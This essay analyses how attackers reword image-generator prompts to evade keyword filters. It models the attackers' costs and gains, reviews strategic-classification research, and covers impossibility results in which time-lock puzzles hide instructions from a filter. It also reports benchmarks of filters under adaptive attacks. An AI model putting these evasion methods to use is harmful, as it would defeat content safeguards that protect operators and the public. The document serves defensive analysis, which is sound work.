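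The list e0–e3 stops 80 percent of the attackers, but it may prevent less than 80 percent of the harm, because the people who remain are the ones who want the picture most. If the harm each person does is proportional to their evasion gain, the total starts at 20 × 1.5 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 230. The last 10 people account for 100 of that, so the list prevents only 57 percent of the harm. However, wanting a picture badly doesn't always make it more harmful, as when a cat club member longs for a picture of a childhood dog.

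Charging a fee for each attempt can partly replace a longer list. With a fee of 3, getting past e0–e1 costs 2 + 3 = 5, which stops all but the 10 most motivated people. The shorter list then works as well as e0–e3 and blocks fewer innocent prompts, but honest users also have to pay the fee.

### A generator that understands more

Suppose a new generator halves every modification cost. The five lists would then let through 50, 50, 30, 30 and 10 people. In this example, the new generator weakens each of the four longer lists exactly as much as deleting its last entry would.

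Companies have a commercial reason to make such upgrades because honest users also write indirect prompts. Abdulrahman and colleagues note that commercial image systems already use language models to rewrite prompts. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large rewriter improved the pictures but made each picture take 1.64 times as long. Building part of this ability into the text encoder increased the time by only 1 percent. The improved encoder also worked in larger generators that use the same encoder, without retraining.

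A better generator can raise the evasion gain as well. If the pictures are more convincing, some attackers will pay more to get them.

### Find once, use many times

Some costs fall even if the generator stays the same. Once an attacker finds an expression that passes the filter, they can reuse it for any number of pictures. If finding it costs F and the attacker makes n pictures with it, the search adds F/n to the cost of each.

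Suppose the list is e0–e2, and nobody knows whether e3 will pass. Finding out costs 8 once, and writing e3 costs 4 each time. Someone who gains 5 per picture would net 1 from each, and someone who gains 10 would net 6, so the search isn't worthwhile for anyone who wants a single picture. But the person who gains 10 comes out ahead after two pictures, and the person who gains 5 after nine.

The search is even more worthwhile if one person shares the result with the rest. The 20 people with a gain of 5 and the 10 with a gain of 10 then earn a total of 20 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 80 from one picture each, for a single search that cost 8. Li and Vorobeychik's models do not include sharing, because each attacker responds to the classifier independently.

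Microsoft describes a similar division of labour in the network it sued. Some members developed tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users made the images, often paying for different levels of service. The suppliers also gave detailed instructions for producing forbidden content, so users didn't have to work out the method themselves.

Sharing doesn't reduce semantic drift, since everyone who uses e3 still gets a worse picture than e0 would have produced. Drift is therefore a more lasting obstacle than the search for a substitute. Sharing can also expose a substitute to the operator. Microsoft was monitoring the network's communication channels, and an operator who learns of a substitute can add it to the list, but only if the filter isn't fixed.

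### Going elsewhere

An attacker who can't get a picture from one service may be able to get it from another system. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open image model and run it without the service's word list. The attacker can then use the plain word instead of rewording the prompt.

In the 2004 model, access to an open model lowers the evasion gain, because a blocked attacker with a good alternative loses less. If a picture from the service is worth S and a picture from the open model is worth V after subtracting the setup cost, the evasion gain is S − V. If V is at least as large as S, the attacker has no reason to try to get past the filter.

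Suppose each of the 50 people values a picture from a free open model at 80 percent of one from the service, and setting up the model costs nothing. Their gains from evading the filter fall from 1.5, 5 and 10 to 0.3, 1 and 2. A list containing only e0 now stops 40 of them, and e0–e1 stops all 50. The operator sees the list stop more people than before, but all 50 still get their pictures. How much this matters depends on whether the operator wants to keep such pictures off its service or prevent anyone from making them.

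Whether an open model is good enough depends partly on how much the attacker would lose by rewording. On the WISE prompts, the open model Qwen-Image scored 0.88 with direct wording, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.80 with indirect wording. An attacker who cared only about this score would have done better with Qwen-Image, even if it were no easier to use. But the attractiveness of the picture counts for only 10 percent of the score, and both generators date from 2025. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* found a clear gap between closed and open generators in 2026, though it tested reasoning about unusual scenes, which an attacker may not need.

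Setting up an open model takes time and sometimes money, but an attacker only has to do it once, so it is more worthwhile for someone who wants hundreds of pictures than for someone who wants one. The heaviest users may therefore be the first to leave a filtered service, so the people who keep trying to get past its filter are not necessarily the most determined.

Microsoft's lawsuit shows that open models don't draw everyone away from hosted ones. People could already download Stable Diffusion in 2024, but the network's customers still used DALL·E. Some of them paid for access, so they must have valued the hosted service more, perhaps for its quality or convenience. It is hard to tell how much more, because the network was selling stolen access and could charge less than the real price.

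## What is the operator's best reply: a longer list, or another kind of filter?

Each longer list looked at least as good as the one before because the count included only the 50 attackers and left out innocent users. Suppose that 10,000 innocent prompts arrive along with the attackers' 50. Listing e0 blocks 2 of these, and adding e1, e2, e3 and e4 in turn blocks another 5, 20, 60 and 300 innocent prompts. The later expressions block more innocent prompts because they are less specific, so more people use them for something else, as dentists do with "canine". Suppose also that the operator loses 10 points for each missed attack and 1 for each false positive.

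| On the list | Attackers who get through | Innocent prompts blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| e0 | 50 | 2 | 502 |
| e0–e1 | 30 | 7 | 307 |
| e0–e2 | 30 | 27 | 327 |
| e0–e3 | 10 | 87 | 187 |
| e0–e4 | 0 | 387 | 387 |

The best list ends at e3 and lets ten attackers through. Adding e4 would stop them, but it would block another 300 innocent prompts to prevent 100 points of harm.

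If "lose" means "leak", the best list, e0–e3, loses and e0–e4 doesn't, even though e0–e4 does twice the damage. An operator who judged filters only by whether anything got through would therefore choose the wrong one. The list e0–e3 still stops 40 of the 50, and no other list of these expressions has a lower total. Another kind of filter would be better only if its total were below 187 after the attackers had adapted to it.

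The list with only e0 is slightly worse than no list, because all 50 attackers know about it and write e1. If there were one more attacker, who typed e0, read the refusal and left, the list would be better than no list, since stopping one attack gains 10 points and listing e0 loses only 2.

The losses also don't fall steadily. Suppose an operator who has already listed e0 adds one entry at a time and stops when the total loss rises. The operator would stop at e0–e1, with a loss of 307, and never discover that e2 and e3 together reduce it to 187.

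The best list depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false positive:

| Cost of a missed attack, if a false positive costs 1 | Best list |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.35 | Nothing |
| 0.35 to 4 | e0–e1 |
| 4 to 30 | e0–e3 |
| More than 30 | e0–e4 |

So two services with the same users and attackers can both be right to use different lists. A service that fears a ruinous lawsuit over one picture should accept many more refusals than the cat club.

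The number of innocent users matters in the same way. With 100,000 innocent prompts and still only 50 attackers, the list e0–e3 would block 870 innocent prompts and lose 970 points, while e0–e1 would lose 370. A growing service may therefore have reason to shorten its list.

Samsinger and colleagues found a similar effect in published results on a classifier of small photographs. Training the classifier to resist attacks lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2 to 87.3 percent. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the retrained classifier did better only when attackers had altered more than about 17 percent of the photographs. In the example, the 50 attackers send only 0.5 percent of the prompts, so the longer list is worth having only because a missed attack is weighted so heavily.

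### Listing a whole paraphrase set

A cautious operator might skip these calculations and list every known paraphrase of a sensitive word. A classifier that learns from examples can take a similar approach by merging each class of interchangeable words into a single feature, which Li and Vorobeychik call equivalence-based classification.

They proposed it because two good practices conflict. Designers usually keep only the most informative words, since a classifier that uses thousands of rare words may learn chance patterns in its training data. But an attacker can freely use any word the designer drops.

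To measure the conflict, they ranked words by how much their frequency differed between malicious and innocent messages, then trained classifiers on the top-ranked words. On Enron email they tried between 5 and 1,000 words, with 3,172 messages for training and 2,000 for testing in each of five rounds, half of them spam. They repeated the test on Ling-Spam and on a set of web advertisements, with four types of classifier. Once simulated attackers responded, the classifiers typically needed more words to reach their lowest error. Evasion could also account for most of the remaining error, especially when attackers could swap one word for another.

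A short keyword list is an extreme case of dropping words, so these results favour a longer list. The evidence for merging whole classes of words is less clear, because merging did poorly on Ling-Spam, although an ordinary classifier already made few errors there. Merging also loses information, because innocent people may use some words in a class more often than others.

In the example, merging e0 to e4 and blocking any prompt that contains one of them gives the list with a loss of 387. The expression e4 causes 300 of the 387 false positives. An operator who expands a list from a thesaurus is likely to add entries like e4, because a thesaurus groups words by meaning, regardless of how often they appear in innocent prompts.

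Li and Vorobeychik's classifiers could limit the damage, because they weighed the merged features against one another. A similar prompt filter could let "tooth" and "dentist" offset "canine". But attackers can exploit this by adding innocent words, an attack that defeated plain naive Bayes and that a keyword filter resists. Adding words to a prompt is riskier than adding them to an email, though, since a prompt that mentions a dentist may produce a picture with a dentist in it.

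### Training against the attacker's reply

Instead of merging words, the operator can predict how attackers will respond to each possible filter and choose the one with the lowest loss after they respond. The table of losses was made this way, but with thousands of words there are far too many filters to compare one by one.

Li and Vorobeychik set the problem up as a Stackelberg game with one operator and many attackers. The operator chooses a weight w_i for each word, and a message whose weights add up to more than zero counts as malicious. Every malicious message in the training data again stands for a separate attacker. The operator's task is to

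minimise α × (loss on innocent messages) + (1 − α) × (loss on malicious messages after the attackers change them) + λ × Σ |w_i|

The number α sets the importance of false positives relative to missed attacks. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false positive, α is 1/11. The last term penalizes reliance on many words, and λ sets how strongly.

The middle term makes the problem hard, because the attackers' changes depend on the weights the operator is still choosing. Li and Vorobeychik start with a few random attacks and find the best weights against those. They then work out how each attacker would respond, add the responses to the collection, and solve again, until the attackers produce nothing new. To save time they group similar attackers, and 80 to 100 groups were enough to get close to the lowest error.

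They compared this method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that also adds up weights, and with two versions of an earlier game-theoretic method. In one set of tests, attackers could make up to 5 units of changes and query the classifier 5 times. In another, the limits were 20 units and 10 queries. The new method did best on all three collections. It also used more words when attackers could make more queries, much as the best list in the example gets longer when attacks do more harm.

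The method's weakness is size, since it can handle only dozens of features. Li and Vorobeychik therefore developed the retraining procedure in their 2018 paper, which repeatedly adds simulated evasions to the training data. It does nearly as well and can handle thousands. Applied to the 50 attackers, with the same costs for both kinds of error, it would go as follows:

| Round | New attacks in the data | Harm if unblocked | Innocent prompts blocked by a new entry | Decision |
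|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 with e0 | 500 | 2 | List e0 |
| 2 | 50 with e1 | 500 | 5 | List e1 |
| 3 | 30 with e2 | 300 | 20 | List e2 |
| 4 | 30 with e3 | 300 | 60 | List e3 |
| 5 | 10 with e4 | 100 | 300 | Leave e4 off |

The procedure ends with the best list. It gets past e0–e1 because the operator adds e2 in round 3, wrongly expecting this to stop 30 attacks. The 30 attackers move to e3 instead, and the operator adds e3 in the next round. An operator who listed every expression that attackers used, without weighing the false positives, would also add e4 and end up with a loss of 387.

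Retraining doesn't always find the best list. If e3 appeared in 250 innocent prompts instead of 60, round 4 would still add it, because 300 is more than 250. The final list would lose 377 points, while the list e0–e1 would lose only 307.

Li and Vorobeychik prove a weaker guarantee. When the procedure stops, the training data already contain whatever each attacker would send against the final classifier. The loss on those data therefore includes all the harm the attackers can still do, and perhaps some they no longer can, so the true loss on the training examples can't exceed it. The guarantee holds only if the simulated attackers find the best evasions and the operator keeps old attacks in the data.

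They tested their two methods on several collections of email and on images of handwritten digits. Retraining usually didn't seem to make the classifier noticeably worse when it wasn't under attack. The retrained classifier also held up well when the real attackers behaved differently from the simulated ones. Simulating attacks is more practical than waiting for real ones, because attackers adapt quickly and labelling new messages by hand is slow. To try retraining, an image service would first need modification costs for its paraphrases. It could estimate them by generating pictures from each paraphrase and checking what they show.

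### Committing to a rule when the costs are known

Hardt and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for an operator who commits to a public rule, but only if the operator knows the cost function for modifications and that function has a particular form. A classification counts as correct if it matches what the person was like before making any changes.

They call a cost function separable if the cost of moving from x to y is

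c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

where c₁ depends only on the starting point and c₂ only on the destination. Buying books fits this form. A family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 pays for 50 more, whichever books it already owns.

With separable costs, the accepted input with the lowest c₂ is the easiest to reach for everyone who has to change their input. Only that lowest value affects who gets in, so the operator may as well use a simple threshold and accept every input whose c₂ is at least that high. This reduces a search through all possible classifiers to a search for one number.

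The resulting method takes a sample of labeled inputs and, for each candidate threshold, counts the errors that would occur if everyone who found it worth the effort to reach the threshold did so. It then picks the threshold with the fewest errors. With enough examples, its accuracy is very likely to be as close as desired to that of the best possible classifier, even when the true rule for telling good inputs from bad is too complicated to learn efficiently.

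The six expressions fit this model if c₂ is the modification cost of each expression (0, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12) and every attacker starts from e0. A list that runs from e0 to e3 is then a threshold rule, because it accepts only expressions with a modification cost of at least 7. The result also explains why blocking e4 and e5 without blocking e3 only adds false positives. The match isn't exact, because Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone gains the same amount from acceptance, while the 50 attackers gain different amounts.

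Separability fails once the filter covers several ideas. Someone who wants a dog would rather write "hound" than "tomcat", and someone who wants a cat would rather write "tomcat", so they disagree about which accepted word has the lowest cost. Hardt and colleagues extend their method to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, which could give each forbidden idea its own function. But the running time grows exponentially with k, and a real service forbids many ideas. If no two ideas share an expression, the operator can avoid this by choosing each idea's list separately, but a shared expression makes the choices for those ideas depend on each other.

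### What if the operator has the costs wrong?

Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 Apontador reviews, half of them spam. They gave each of 15 features only a rough cost. The simulated spammers responded according to a cost function the classifier hadn't been trained on. The method still beat a support vector machine that ignored gaming, even when spammers changed their reviews only a little. Mixing the two classifiers often gave a better compromise than either alone.

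Theory is less reassuring. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) considers an operator who must commit to a single classifier before seeing how people respond. It proves that, in the worst case, any error in the estimated cost can leave a classifier that would have been perfect under that estimate doing no better than guessing.

A modest error in estimating an evasion's cost can matter a lot when the estimate and the true cost fall on opposite sides of some group's evasion gain. In the example with 50 attackers, suppose the operator believes that e3 costs 5.5, when it really costs 4. The operator expects the 20 attackers with a gain of 5 to give up once e2 is on the list, so it stops there and expects a loss of 127. In fact all 20 write e3, and the loss is 327. Believing that e3 costs 3 would have done no harm, because neither 3 nor 4 is enough to deter those attackers.

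*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) suggests handling this uncertainty by considering a range of plausible costs and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result across that range. If e3 might cost either 4 or 5.5, the list e0–e2 could lose 327 points, while e0–e3 loses 187 in both cases. The careful choice is therefore e0–e3, although it loses 60 points unnecessarily if the higher estimate is right.

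In the same paper, the operator can also change the costs by charging a fee. With a fee of 3 per attempt, getting past e0–e3 costs 7 + 3 = 10, which is just enough to deter the last ten attackers and reduces the loss from 187 to 87. But honest users also pay the fee on all 10,000 of their prompts, so the 100 points saved come to only 0.01 per prompt. Ignoring the revenue, the fee is worthwhile only if it bothers an honest user less than a hundredth as much as a wrongful refusal does.

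### Paraphrases as a graph

Later researchers replaced the cost function with a graph, which is closer to a paraphrase set. In Lechner and Urner's *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022), each point in the graph is an input, and an arrow runs from x to x′ if changing x into x′ costs no more than acceptance is worth. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) converts costs into arrows in the same way. For an attacker with a gain of 5, arrows lead from e0 to e1, e2 and e3, and a gain of 10 adds an arrow to e4. A list stops an attacker if it contains the expression the attacker wants and every expression reached by an arrow from it.

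The operator no longer needs exact costs, only a correct set of arrows. Lechner and Urner prove that a mistaken graph raises their bound on the loss by at most the share of inputs the mistake could affect. In the example with the wrong cost for e3, the missing arrow affects 20 people out of about 10,000, or 0.2 percent. Their measure understates the loss here because it counts all errors equally. At 10 points for each missed attack, those 20 people account for the whole difference between 127 and 327.

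An operator might aim for a filter that gives nobody a reason to reword. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) shows that the operator loses nothing by considering only such filters if the possible changes are transitive, meaning that if x can become y and y can become z, then x can become z. The operator can take any filter and also accept, as written, every prompt that could have been reworded to get past it. Because changes are transitive, no prompt that is still refused can be reworded into an accepted one.

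Paraphrases are often not transitive. "Canine" can replace "dog", and "eye tooth" can replace "canine", but "eye tooth" can't replace "dog". Limited budgets also make an attacker's moves non-transitive. An attacker with a gain of 5 would move from e0 to e3 at a cost of 4, and one who started at e3 might move to e4 at a cost of 3, but no attacker with that gain would move from e0 to e4 at a cost of 7.

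Without transitivity, requiring that nobody have a reason to reword can make the filter useless. In Lechner and Urner's example, inputs are points on a line, and everyone can move one step in either direction. The only rules that give nobody a reason to move are to accept everything and to refuse everything. If half the inputs are good, both rules are wrong half the time. A vocabulary in which each word is close in meaning to the next has the same problem, because wherever the list ends, its last entry has an unlisted neighbour.

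That neighbour may be harmless. If the club lists "canine", the person most likely to switch to "eye tooth" is the dentist, who was entitled to a picture. Lechner and Urner count an error whenever a deserving person has to change anything, whereas *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) counts no loss if the person ends up accepted. Suppose that 60 of the 87 innocent users whom e0–e3 block reword their prompts and get their pictures. The loss is 187 by the first method and 127 by the second. The true loss is presumably in between, because rewording is a nuisance, but a smaller one than getting no picture.

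An operator who learns the filter from examples also has to worry about how many arrows there are. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, assume that each input can change into at most k others. They show that the number of mistakes an operator may have to make while learning depends heavily on what the operator sees:

- If the operator sees each original input before choosing a rule, the number grows with the logarithm of k.
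- If the operator sees only the altered inputs, it grows in proportion to k, at least for methods that don't use randomness.

A prompt with ten replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. The base-2 logarithm of that number is only about 26, so the two cases differ greatly. Both results assume that the operator knows the graph. Cohen and colleagues also show that an operator who knows only that the true graph belongs to a finite collection can still learn, but with a weaker guarantee.

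An image service normally sees only the prompts people submit, which makes it harder to learn how attackers reword them. But many attackers probably try the plain wording first, so a service that records refused prompts and what the same account submits next can see both the original wording and its replacement. An operator who discards these records makes the list harder to improve.

### A classifier behind the list

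The lists so far treat every use of an expression alike. A classifier that reads the rest of the prompt could block the attackers' uses of e4 and allow most of the 300 innocent ones. The operator could still use a list to block the clearest expressions and pass prompts with doubtful ones to the classifier, which would then check only a few hundred prompts instead of 10,000.

Suppose the classifier catches 70 percent of the attackers' prompts and wrongly blocks 10 percent of the innocent prompts it reads. The operator might use it only for e4, or for e2 and e3 as well. The result depends on whether attackers get one uncertain try or can keep looking until they find a prompt the classifier misses.

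| Filter | Loss if attackers get one try | Loss if attackers find the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| List e0–e3 | 187 | 187 |
| List e0–e3, classifier for e4 | 117 | 217 |
| List e0–e1, classifier for e2–e4 | 75 | 345 |

If attackers get only one try, a 30 percent chance of success is too low for most of them to bother. In the last row, only the ten attackers with a gain of 10 write e2, and three of them get through. That makes 30 points for missed attacks, 7 for innocent prompts that the list blocks, and 38 for those that the classifier blocks. But if attackers can find the gaps with little effort, all 30 who are willing to write e2 succeed, and the filter does much worse than the plain list.

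The operator's choice therefore depends on how well the classifier holds up once attackers have studied it. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of that. In the last row, the combination beats the plain list if no more than 14 of the 50 attackers get through. Using the classifier only for e4 is less risky because it can save 70 points and lose at most 30.

### Can any prompt filter be guaranteed to work?

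Two theoretical papers come close to the claim that every prompt filter must fail, although both are about language models. If the claim is true, an operator can't solve the problem by replacing a word list with another kind of filter.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish semantic rules, which forbid certain meanings, from syntactic rules, which forbid certain patterns in the text. The cat club is using a syntactic rule, its list, to enforce a semantic one, "no dogs".

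Glukhov and colleagues first argue from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. Prompts to a language model can contain programs, so no filter can correctly judge the meaning of all such prompts. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and accept prompts of limited length. It is even less relevant to ordinary image prompts, which describe scenes and contain no programs.

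Glukhov and colleagues' other main result concerns the model's output. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can undo. Any permitted answer might then be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter that also had to block encoded forbidden answers would have to block everything or nothing. They state that this doesn't prove the same about filters on prompts. The result also depends on counting an answer as forbidden even when it is unreadable without decoding, whereas image services mostly object to what a viewer can see.

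Neither result applies to a keyword filter, because it only checks whether a listed expression is present, which a program can always do. This is easier than judging what a text means. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a text can satisfy every syntactic rule and still have a forbidden meaning. Permitted requests can also combine into something forbidden, and no filter that judges one request at a time can rule this out.

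Accepting only prompts from a list approved in advance is one syntactic rule that does come with a guarantee. The club could offer a menu of ten cats, ten activities and ten places, and check all 1,000 pictures itself. But if only 1 percent of the 10,000 innocent prompts fitted the menu, the club would refuse the other 9,900, and its loss would be almost 20 times the loss from having no filter.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* deals with filters on prompts directly. Its main theorem rests on these assumptions:

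1. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are coded messages that are quick to write but that nobody can read without a long calculation.
2. The filter runs much faster than the model it protects, and can't inspect the model's inner workings.
3. Innocent prompts are varied enough that a malicious one can hide among them.

The proof constructs a model and a matching source of malicious prompts. Each malicious prompt looks like a harmless one but contains an instruction that can be read only by solving a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction, but the filter has too little time to solve it and so can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. Related theorems cover filters that may rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it, and models that share a secret with the attacker. When the model and attacker share a secret, giving the filter more time helps only if it is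 enough to break the encryption.

A word list easily meets the assumption about speed. But the theorem doesn't show that any existing image generator behaves like the model in the proof, which has to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. The paper concedes that its model may be contrived, but argues that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them, and cites the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the digital currency Ethereum.

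Neither paper explains why word lists fail in practice. "Hound" gets past the club's filter because nobody listed it, and a slightly better filter would catch it without solving any puzzle. The theorem about time-lock puzzles applies equally to fast classifiers and lists, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It gives a better reason to use checks it doesn't cover, such as those that use the generator's own internal vectors.

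The operator can also check the finished picture. The paper has an impossibility result for output filters too, but it applies only when harm is hard to recognise in the output itself. According to the paper, an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A dog in a picture is easy to recognise, however the prompt described it. A fake photograph of a politician's arrest is harder to judge, because the harm depends on whether the arrest happened and on what people do with the picture.

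## How do filters fare in tests, and what do current services use?

Whether an operator should replace a list with a classifier depends on how each performs once attackers have adapted to it. Most published tests do something easier, running the same prompts through several filters and counting the errors. These counts can still show how much worse a list performs when the wording changes.

### A list of meanings

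In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Latent Guard, their filter that compares a prompt's vectors with those of forbidden concepts. It still needs a list, but the entries stand for meanings instead of spellings. The encoder's own vectors don't reliably show whether a concept is present, because every other word in the prompt also affects them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small extra layer on top of the encoder. For each listed concept, this layer gives the most weight to the related part of the prompt, such as "murdered" in "a man gets murdered" when the concept is "murder". The layer then produces one vector for the concept and one for the prompt, and the filter blocks the prompt if the two point in nearly the same direction.

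During training, the layer learned to place each concept close to prompts that contain it and far from other prompts, including a safe version of each forbidden prompt, such as "a man gets kissed". When training included these safe versions, the filter rated a forbidden prompt with a synonym as more suspicious than a safe prompt about 91 percent of the time. Without them, the figure was 61 percent, and guessing would give 50.

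No public dataset paired forbidden prompts with the concepts in them, so Liu and colleagues had a language model write one. It covers 723 harmful concepts and contains 226,104 prompts, with 56,526 in each of four versions. One version names the concept, one uses a synonym, one contains text that a program altered to hide the concept, and one is a safe counterpart. The researchers used 578 concepts for training and kept the other 145 for a separate test.

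The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method classified correctly for the 578 concepts. Half the prompts in each column are safe, so a filter that let everything through would score 50%.

| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5 | 54.9 | 58.7 |
| CLIPScore (existing similarity measure) | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.4 |
| BERTScore (existing similarity measure) | 63.2 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
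| Language model | 74.7 | 76.4 | 86.7 |
| Latent Guard | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 |

The safe prompts are the same in every column, so the fall in the list's accuracy from 80.5 to 54.9 percent comes entirely from the forbidden ones. Since these make up half the test, the list caught about 51 fewer of every 100 forbidden prompts once synonyms replaced the listed words. With the 145 other concepts, its accuracy fell from 89.5 to 48.2 percent, which means it caught about 83 fewer of every 100 forbidden prompts, and so at most about 17 of every 100 with synonyms.

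The list of 578 concepts probably lost less because it included some of the synonyms, as Liu and colleagues point out. A longer list covers more paraphrases by accident. But the longer list was also less accurate on prompts that named the concept, perhaps because it blocked more safe prompts.

These results support one premise of the argument against lists, that an unlisted equivalent is usually available. A language model found synonyms for hundreds of concepts, and most of them were not on the list. The results are weaker evidence about a keyword-and-paraphrase filter, because nobody added the synonyms to the list before testing it. They also don't show that rewording is worth the attacker's effort, since the scores depend on the text of the prompts, not the pictures.

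Latent Guard lost only four points when synonyms replaced the listed words, so an operator who lists "dog" doesn't also have to list "hound". But the operator still has to list the right concepts. On a collection of prompts from real users, Latent Guard classified 79.4 percent correctly with all 578 concepts on its list and 60.0 percent with half of them.

### A list written after the prompts

The best single filter in T2I-RiskyPrompt, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, was a word list. They started with 12,251 prompts covering 14 kinds of risk, from bloody scenes to company logos. They removed near-duplicates and any prompt whose pictures didn't show the intended risk, which left 6,432. To test the filters, they made two pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompt as a success if a detector found the risk in either picture.

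| Filter | Prompts that still produced a risky picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Word list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| Image classifier for pornography | 66.2% |
| Q16, a broader image classifier | 51.0% |
| All four filters together | 8.9% |

The word list had an unusual advantage because Zhang and colleagues made it from the benchmark's own prompts, after finding that existing public lists missed many of the risks. For most kinds of risk, they listed the 20 most frequent keywords. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that appeared.

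The list did well in this test, where the operator had read the attackers' prompts before writing it. It did badly in Liu and colleagues' test, where the prompts changed and the list stayed the same. We would expect both results from the game.

The benchmark also contains no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how many of them the list would block. The listed words include "dark", "cash", "store", "smoke" and "ants". A service that used this list would block a request for a picture of a corner store. If it also matched letters inside longer words, it would block "elephants", which contains "ants".

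Word lists work better on names. With the list in place, 2.3 percent of the prompts for logos and 3.0 percent of those for cartoon characters still produced a risky picture, compared with 62.7 and 58.8 percent with the text classifier. Names are easy to list and have few synonyms, while a classifier trained to recognise sex and violence is unlikely to flag a prompt for Winnie the Pooh. The list was weakest on the catch-all groups, such as disturbing pictures that aren't frightening, where 29.4 percent of the prompts still succeeded.

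The image classifiers did poorly because their training was narrow. The first classifier cut explicit pornography from 97.6 to 17.2 percent but hardly affected bloody scenes. Models that read both text and pictures were more adaptable. When Zhang and colleagues gave six such models general definitions of each risk, the models recognised between 59 and 76 percent of the risky pictures. When the instructions described exactly what to look for in each picture, a small model recognised 91.8 percent. People had written those descriptions after examining pictures from the same prompts, so a service checking a new picture would have less information.

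### When the attacker responds to the filter

A static test gives every filter the same prompts, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change the prompts in response to the filter. Only the adaptive kind resembles the game of Dalvi and colleagues, though it usually leaves out modification costs.

The six expressions from the earlier examples show how much this matters. Suppose a static test contains each equally often, and an adaptive test uses a program that keeps rewording a prompt until it passes the filter, even if the resulting picture is bad. The last column uses the 50 attackers, who know the list and give up when they would lose more by rewording than they gain.

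| On the list | Static test: prompts blocked | Program that ignores costs: attacks stopped | The 50 attackers: share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| e0 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| e0–e2, e4 and e5 | 83% | 0% | 40% |
| e0–e3 | 67% | 0% | 80% |

The wrong list scores highest on the static test because the test gives full credit for blocking e4 and e5, which few attackers would use, and deducts little for missing e3. The program that leaves out costs finds a gap in every list, so its results don't distinguish good lists from useless ones.

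Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive tests, using five automatic methods to rewrite prompts. Some kinds of rewritten prompt often got past the word list but not the text classifier, and others did the reverse. All four filters together resisted attacks better than any single filter, though some attacks still succeeded. The word list's lead in the static test was therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist attackers who adapt.

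Some tests that use adversarial prompts are still static. The altered prompts in Liu and colleagues' dataset hid the concept from a word list but kept nearly the same vectors in the text encoder. Latent Guard uses those vectors, so it kept most of the information it relies on. An attacker who knew about Latent Guard would try to lower its similarity score instead. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes another defence, argues that any filter with a fixed similarity threshold is highly vulnerable to small changes that bring a prompt just under it. The attacker then has to close the gap between the prompt's score and the threshold, as with naive Bayes.

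Collections of adversarial prompts also go out of date. Alibaba's *InGuard* (2026) tested a collection tuned to older generators on five newer ones, and between 1 and 26 percent of those prompts produced a pornographic picture. Alibaba's own test prompts, which describe real photographs without any attempt at evasion, did so between 31 and 77 percent of the time. A filter that blocks the older collection may therefore be blocking attacks that no longer work.

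None of these tests measures how much effort, risk or compromise real attackers will accept. Programs run the attacks, so they don't stop as a person might out of boredom, after losing an account or because the picture's details are wrong. The tests count an attack as successful whenever a detector finds forbidden content, even if no attacker would want the picture. To measure what attackers will accept, researchers would have to ask people to pursue a particular picture and record how many tries they made, what they settled for and when they gave up.

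### Watching the picture form

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, retested Latent Guard on eight collections of forbidden prompts, most of them from earlier research on attacks. They set each filter's threshold so that it refused 5 percent of innocent prompts. Latent Guard caught between 40 and 43 percent of the forbidden prompts, depending on the generator, and a text classifier caught 25 percent. These results aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024, because the prompts and thresholds differ, but Latent Guard clearly did worse on prompts from other sources than on its own prompts.

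Li and colleagues' own method reads the generator's internal activity while the picture is forming. Many diffusion models calculate every step twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference, which shows what the prompt contributes to the picture, to strengthen the prompt's influence. Li and colleagues record this difference after steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50, reduce it to a short list of averages, and use a simple classifier to decide whether to stop. The method caught 92 to 96 percent of the forbidden prompts on five generators, again while refusing 5 percent of innocent prompts. It also saved more than 60 percent of the time a blocked picture would otherwise have taken.

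A synonym is less useful against such a check, because "hound" will produce a dog only if the generator's activity starts to resemble its activity for "dog". But the detectors in this test covered only nudity and violence. The attack collections also weren't designed to defeat them, so the high scores don't measure how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

*DiSCO* (2026) reports weaker results for a defence under attack. The defence adjusts the prompt to steer the generator away from unsafe pictures, using a few examples of the system's earlier safe and unsafe output. Across four kinds of attack, it reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9 to 18.8 percent.

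Another option is to train the generator to refuse. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tried this with a harmless subject. Its models learned to refuse most requests for pictures of feet, but only one ever refused when the prompt used a rare expression for feet. A trainer who doesn't know an expression can't test for it, so training the generator to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will catch paraphrases nobody thought of.

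### Innocent prompts that services refuse

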